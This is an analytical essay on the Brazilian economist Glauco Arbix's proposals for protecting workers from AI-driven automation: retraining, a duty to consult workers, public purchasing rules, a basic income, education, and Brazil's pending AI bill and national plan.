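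Posner also argues that even a successful subsidy would only delay the problem, because it keeps people in jobs that a machine could do better and more cheaply, and they eventually find out. People take pride in work partly because they believe society values it. If the United States had paid to preserve buggy-whip makers' jobs when cars replaced carriages, he writes, the work would hardly give anyone much self-respect today.

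Arbix can answer the second point with what he said in the interview. He recommends hybrid work because it performs better, so the people in it would be doing something useful. But this is true only while people add something the machine lacks, and Arbix himself said in 2025 that AI is entering areas once thought to be a human monopoly.

He has no good answer to the first point. The G&T machinists show how the same machine can help the worker who stays and make another worker unnecessary, even if it is called "augmentation".

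There is still a case for delay, though this is again a reconstruction. Posner expects sudden mass unemployment to damage mental health and politics so badly that no safety net would be enough. If much of the harm comes from the speed of job losses, then ten more years for older workers to retire and younger ones to train for other work would be worth some sacrifice.

### Competition

The third objection is that every firm has a choice, but competition keeps that choice from mattering much. Suppose one company keeps its workers and makes a product for R$100, while a rival replaces its workers and makes it for R$90. The rival cuts its price and takes the customers. The first company must then copy the rival or shrink, and its workers lose their jobs either way. Even managers as far-sighted as Arbix would like can be driven out of business this way. Dora Kaufman, in the same booklet, expects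 Brazilian firms to adopt AI "inexorably" to stay competitive.

Arbix partly concedes this. He contrasts a capitalism in which firms dismiss people for short-term profit with one in which they look further ahead, and admits that his view contains "a dose" of idealism. He would reply that the R$90 is often an illusion, because robots are expensive and soon obsolete. Where he is right, as at Saginaw and Sindelfingen, firms that automate too much lose ground to competitors. But he gives no reason to think such cases are typical, and they become less likely as machines become more flexible.

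Where replacing people really is cheaper, one firm cannot hold out alone, so government has to respond. Arbix suggests a law that would make companies discuss automation plans with their workers. A rule that binds every firm would at least stop the careful ones from losing out to the rest, though he does not offer it as an answer to competition. On Brandão's account of excessive automation, part of the rival's R$10 advantage may also come from tax breaks, which a government can remove. Both measures work better for banks and hospitals than for carmakers, whose foreign competitors follow other rules.

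### What evidence would decide it

Existing studies mostly measure whether firms grew after adopting a technology. That can't settle the argument, because a firm may grow by taking work from others. Researchers would need to follow whole industries for several years, recording jobs, pay and market share at firms that used AI to replace people, at similar firms that used it to assist them, and at their rivals. If the firms that kept people stayed competitive, Arbix would be right about hybrid work. If they lost customers or began replacing people too, the competition objection would stand.

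Testing Comin's claim requires a comparison between countries. If a carmaker installs the same equipment in Germany and Brazil, researchers could check whether the Brazilian plant, where labour is cheaper, uses more people per car. If both plants use the same number, the equipment's design has left local managers little choice about staffing. To test Posner's claim, governments that subsidise complementary AI would have to count jobs across the whole occupation, including at firms that received no subsidy, and count them again after the subsidies end.

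In 2021, 46 countries or blocs had national AI strategies or were preparing them. As a simpler start, Brandão proposed that researchers check whether these strategies offered incentives only to automate or also to create new tasks for people, and whether companies responded.

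## What Arbix proposes for firms, the state and education

If firms can choose between machines that replace people and machines that work with them, someone has to give them a reason to keep people. Arbix made most of his suggestions for how to do this in the May 2023 interview with Noujaim and colleagues. He said who should act but did not provide a budget or draft law.

### How his position moved

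In October 2018, according to Julião's paraphrase, Arbix was betting on companies to retrain the employees whose work they were about to automate, rather than on two other remedies under discussion, a universal minimum income and a tax on robots that take jobs. Julião also quotes Arbix as giving the state an important role. Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen of the Technical University of Dortmund, who spoke at the meeting, came to much the same conclusion. He expected moderate job losses but a large skills gap.

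By January 2020 Arbix was less confident and called training programmes insufficient. In May 2023 he said that retraining everyone would not be possible, so proposals such as a universal basic income were worth considering.

Arbix still supported retraining and asked firms for it in the same answer. His support for a basic income was lukewarm. Later in the interview he said that if the country split 20/80, it would take an awful lot of compensatory benefits to repair the damage. He seems to see cash as an expensive remedy and to prefer preventing the split.

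Arbix changed his mind about how many people retraining can reach, but he didn't say why. ChatGPT appeared between his two later statements, but his doubts predate it. His 2023 position is close to a recommendation that Unesco adopted in 2021, which Nazareno and colleagues summarise as retraining the workers at risk and building a safety net for those the labour market cannot absorb.

### Retraining before the machines arrive

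Arbix bases his request to firms on how early they plan their investments, which he said is two, three or even four years ahead. A firm that plans to automate a department in 2029, for example, knows roughly whose work will change, even if it can't say how many people will be affected, and could start training them in 2027.

Learning a trade takes about two to four years. José Pastore, the USP professor who described the supermarket stock manager, points to Germany's dual system, in which teenagers divide each week between a school and a company and qualify, for example as electricians, after three or four years. An adult with a job and a family is unlikely to learn faster, so a firm would have to start training workers almost as soon as it begins to plan.

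Arbix's timetable suits factories better than the banks and law firms where generative AI now threatens jobs. A welding robot takes years to plan and install, but an office can subscribe to a chatbot without a long investment plan.

Cost is a further obstacle. The firm pays for the course, and the worker can take the new skill to a competitor, a real risk given Brazil's high job turnover. Pastore adds that many companies have no managers who know how to teach. Schools can teach but don't know which skills firms need, and government knows neither how to teach nor what firms need, though it can direct money. He wants firms, schools and government to work together. Some Brazilian companies already do this with engineering schools or with Senai, industry's training service, but he describes them as isolated cases.

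The evidence on retraining is only mildly encouraging. In *What Works?* (2018), the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber pooled more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes. The average effect was close to zero in the short run but grew over two to three years, and the gains were larger in programmes that built skills. In *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017), David McKenzie of the World Bank reviewed experiments in poorer countries and found that for every 100 people offered vocational training, fewer than three found a job they would not have found anyway.

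Most of these programmes taught people who were out of work. Arbix wants firms to teach people who still have jobs, and the employer should know which skills it will need, so the results could be better. But the workers he has in mind are among the hardest to teach. Álvaro Comin says that Brazil's displaced factory workers are typically middle-aged or older men with a secondary education at most, and that they are not easy to train through more formal schooling.

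*IA, trabalho e desigualdade*, an undated slide presentation on the Brazilian Senate's website, suggests that Brazil spends very little on training workers. It puts the share of the workers' fund FAT that goes to training at 0.004%. The FAT, which mainly pays for unemployment insurance and a yearly bonus for low earners, spends very roughly R$100 billion a year, so 0.004% would be about R$4 million, or four centavos per worker. This figure is not a reliable measure of what Brazil spends on training. The slides give neither a source nor a year for it, and it is so low that it may contain a misplaced decimal point or cover only a single budget line. Even a correct figure would leave out the public technical schools and Senai, which industry funds through a payroll levy.

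### A duty to discuss automation with workers

Arbix also asked why Brazil should not have a law requiring companies to discuss their automation plans with workers in advance. He acknowledged that this might be excessive interference, but said it depends on one's point of view. In his view, preserving jobs and retraining people are part of any minimally advanced society and are in companies' own interest.

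Germany has had such a duty for decades. Under its Works Constitution Act, an employer must tell the works council, a body that employees elect, about plans for new technical equipment and working methods early enough for the council's suggestions to influence them. Since 2021 the act has mentioned AI by name. In companies with more than 20 employees, the employer must also negotiate with the council over changes that seriously harm the workforce. The council can usually force the employer to pay compensation, but it cannot forbid the change.

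German factories have one of the highest robot densities in the world despite this duty. This is evidence against the fear that consultation would stop modernisation, but it doesn't show that consultation saves jobs.

Brazil already has some legal basis to build on. Its 1988 constitution promises workers protection from automation "in the form of the law", but Congress went decades without passing a general law to provide it. In June 2022 the Supreme Federal Court ruled that employers must involve the union before a mass dismissal, although they don't need its consent. By then, the firm may already have bought the machines. Arbix's proposed law would move the discussion earlier, when the firm can still choose a different machine or start a training course.

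The proposal's weak point is that many workers have no one to speak for them. Comin says that Brazilian unions grew strong among people who stayed with one employer for 20 or 30 years, like the metalworkers of São Bernardo do Campo, and that this kind of employment is disappearing. Many German workplaces, especially small ones, have no works council either. In Brazil, a consultation law would help most those registered employees who work in large firms and have an active union, but it wouldn't help informal workers, because they have no employer to consult them.

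### Public purchasing and Finep's loans

Arbix said the state is a gigantic buyer in health, education, policing, the courts and urban transport. It could require the systems it buys, and the projects it supports, to share tasks with people. For example, a public hospital buying appointment software could choose a system that proposes a schedule for a clerk to check and correct, and reject one that replaces the clerk.

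Arbix, who ran Finep, said the agency never required applicants to create jobs, but it asked them to estimate how many jobs their project would generate, and the estimate was important in deciding whether to grant a loan.

Loan applicants' job projections are an odd tool for someone who distrusts job forecasts. Applicants have good reason to be optimistic, and Arbix did not say whether Finep checked the projections afterwards. A lender could check them, because Brazilian companies must already report their staff, pay and hours to the labour ministry. It could compare the projection with the payroll three years later and consider the result when the firm applied again.

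Dora Kaufman says that the idea that investment creates jobs belongs to the twentieth century, and that much of today's investment goes into automation. If she is right, an honest job projection will often be zero or negative. Asking for projections would still show Finep which projects cut jobs, but it might find few that pass.

The state is also in an awkward position to defend jobs, because it automates too. Kaufman notes that public bodies need fewer employees as their services go digital. A health secretary with a tight budget may want software that replaces clerks. Posner's objection applies to purchasing as much as to subsidies, because software that shares tasks with one clerk may make another unnecessary.

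Arbix told the interviewers, however, that government has no right to freeze technology or define its course in advance, and must not stifle inventiveness. The state can respect this limit and still put conditions on its purchases, as long as it only decides what to buy and leaves companies free to develop and sell other systems. This is harder in markets where the state is almost the only customer, such as software for courts or police forces.

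### A basic income, and who would pay for it

Arbix gave his case for a basic income in one sentence, and named no amount and no source of money.

Arbix had in mind the people whom retraining cannot reach, but a universal payment goes to everyone. Paying R$300 a month to each of about 210 million Brazilians would cost roughly R$760 billion a year, more than four times the cost of Bolsa Família, the federal benefit for poor families. Paying only people who lose their jobs to machines would be far cheaper, but they would be hard to identify. No official could say whether a driver's fares fell because of AI, and informal workers have no dismissal letter to show. This difficulty is a fair argument for paying everyone, or at least everyone below a certain income, though Arbix doesn't make it.

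Pastore says no country has managed to introduce a universal minimum income. Brazil has had a law providing for one since 2004, but the law lets governments phase the income in, starting with the neediest, and they have never extended it to everyone.

Pastore proposes a tax on technology as a source of money. When a robot replaces an employee, the employee and the employer both stop paying into social insurance, and nobody contributes for the robot, yet the system remains responsible for the person. A Brazilian employer typically contributes 20% of wages. If software replaces a clerk who earns R$3,000 a month, social insurance loses the employer's R$600 a month and the clerk's own contribution. Pastore would recover such losses by taxing the technologies that raise productivity. He credits the idea to Bill Gates and admits that it is very controversial and that tax specialists dislike discussing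 it.

The hardest part of a robot tax is deciding what to tax. An inspector can count robots, but nobody can say how many tellers' work a bank app does. A broad tax would also fall on tools that help workers. One argument for the tax is that labour is taxed more heavily than AI, a point for which the Senate slides cite Daron Acemoglu. Where that is true, a modest tax would partly correct a bias towards replacing people. Arbix passed over the robot tax in 2018 and did not return to it in 2023, which leaves his basic income proposal without a source of funding.

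Money would not replace everything people lose, either. Comin describes workers in Europe and the United States who feel left behind by the technological revolution and have become deeply resentful. They have lost prestige and self-esteem as well as pay. A monthly transfer helps them pay the rent, but it probably does little to ease their resentment.

### Schools, technicians and engineers

Arbix's most consistent proposal concerns education. The most recent version is in *Uma IA responsável não emergirá de forma automática*, a December 2025 newspaper article he wrote with Carlos Américo Pacheco, a former head of the research funder FAPESP, and Alexandre Freire, an engineering director at Google. They call for a leap in digital infrastructure and in the training of professionals, and say that universities, companies and governments must make the effort together.

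The article is mainly about students, researchers and specialists. Brazil needs them, but more AI engineers from USP will not directly lead to a job for a fare collector.

Kaufman would give priority to good technical schooling, because specialist technicians without a degree can do several of the jobs connected with AI. She also wants universities to make their courses more flexible and closer to the labour market. Pastore is more concerned with what schools teach than with the type of school. He thinks workers can keep up with technology only if they can think, which takes a command of language, mathematics and science. He says many schools with a good reputation mostly teach pupils to pass exams.

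The Senate slides go further than Kaufman, using David Autor's idea that AI can rebuild the middle class. They propose new occupations that would require shorter courses and the use of AI, such as a "diagnostician" who handles routine medical diagnosis, or a legal technician. Nurses could hold consultations and accountants could file lawsuits. Patients and clients would pay less, and people without long degrees would get well-paid work. Doctors and lawyers would surely fight the plan, because it breaks what the slides call their "monopoly". The plan also assumes that technicians will still be needed. If AI can diagnose well enough to guide someone with little training, a clinic may soon question whether it needs to employ that person.

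Schooling takes many years, and a child who started school when Arbix gave his 2018 talk is still there. Better schools are the right answer to the inequality he describes, but they can do little for people who are 50 now.

### What the AI bill and the national plan offer

Pacheco and his co-authors mention bill 2338/2023, Brazil's proposed AI law, as part of a debate well under way. The bill regulates AI systems according to their risk. Nazareno and colleagues quote the two passages that touch on work in the version the Senate passed.

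Article 14 classifies AI as high-risk if it screens job applicants, evaluates employees or makes decisions on promotion and dismissal. Companies would have to test such systems, keep records, guard against bias and assess the likely effects before putting them on the market. These rules would protect people from unfair decisions by software, but not from being replaced by it. The article would not apply, for example, if a firm's managers dismissed all its clerks because a chatbot did their work.

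Article 58 comes closer to Arbix's concerns. It requires the AI regulators to work with the labour ministry on guidelines that reduce the risk of job displacement, give weight to collective bargaining and encourage continuous training for people in work. This still falls well short of the duty he suggested, because the article does not oblige any firm to consult or train its workers.

Even this much is not yet law. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024), and a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies held 12 hearings on it between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he had an understanding with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026), and in July Congress delayed it until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso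 adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). By October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November.

Time is short. Grandi (2026) reports in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* that on 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess on 23 December, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities. A new Congress takes office in February. Fleck and Martins (2026), in *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?*, describe its majority as far-right and expect any regulation of technology to become extremely difficult.

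The national AI plan doesn't have to wait for Congress in the same way. The government presented it in July 2024, promising R$23 billion over four years. The proposal allocated about R$13.8 billion to innovation in companies and R$1.15 billion, or 5%, to spreading AI knowledge and training people. Nazareno and colleagues observe that governments in general now pay attention to training, but less than to making their industries competitive. They recommend steering investment towards sectors that raise employment and wages.

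Arbix's experience at Finep is relevant because the agency manages the federal science fund that was to supply much of the plan's money. If the government wanted to favour AI that works with people, it could start by setting conditions on the fund's loans, without passing a new law.

### The chair that USP shares with Google

On 2 December 2025, the day the article appeared, USP and Google launched the Responsible AI chair, led by Pacheco, at the university's Institute of Advanced Studies. In his launch speech, Arbix listed the labour market among the chair's intended subjects, along with regulation and the safety of AI systems. He said there were strong signs of a negative effect on work and promised proposals for regulation that would balance society's safety with innovation.

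The chair has good reasons to involve Google, which employs the algorithm designers that the chair lacks. Pacheco and colleagues add that the company planned to open an engineering office in São Paulo in 2026 and was hiring Brazilians to work on its products. A university would also learn less about AI if it studied the subject without talking to the firms that make it.

The risk is equally clear, because Google sells the kind of technology that employers use to automate work, and the chair intends to propose rules for that technology. Arbix acknowledged that differences might arise and trusted permanent dialogue to overcome them. Dialogue can't replace a contract that lets researchers choose their questions and publish whatever they find. Neither the speech nor the article mentions such terms, though they may exist.

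The article Arbix signed with a Google director lists discrimination, privacy and disinformation as risks of AI, but not job losses. In his own speech that day, he did mention the effect on work. The article's omission is weak evidence about the chair's independence, since the article is short and was written to announce a launch. A better test will be whether the chair publishes research on employment that is unwelcome to Google.
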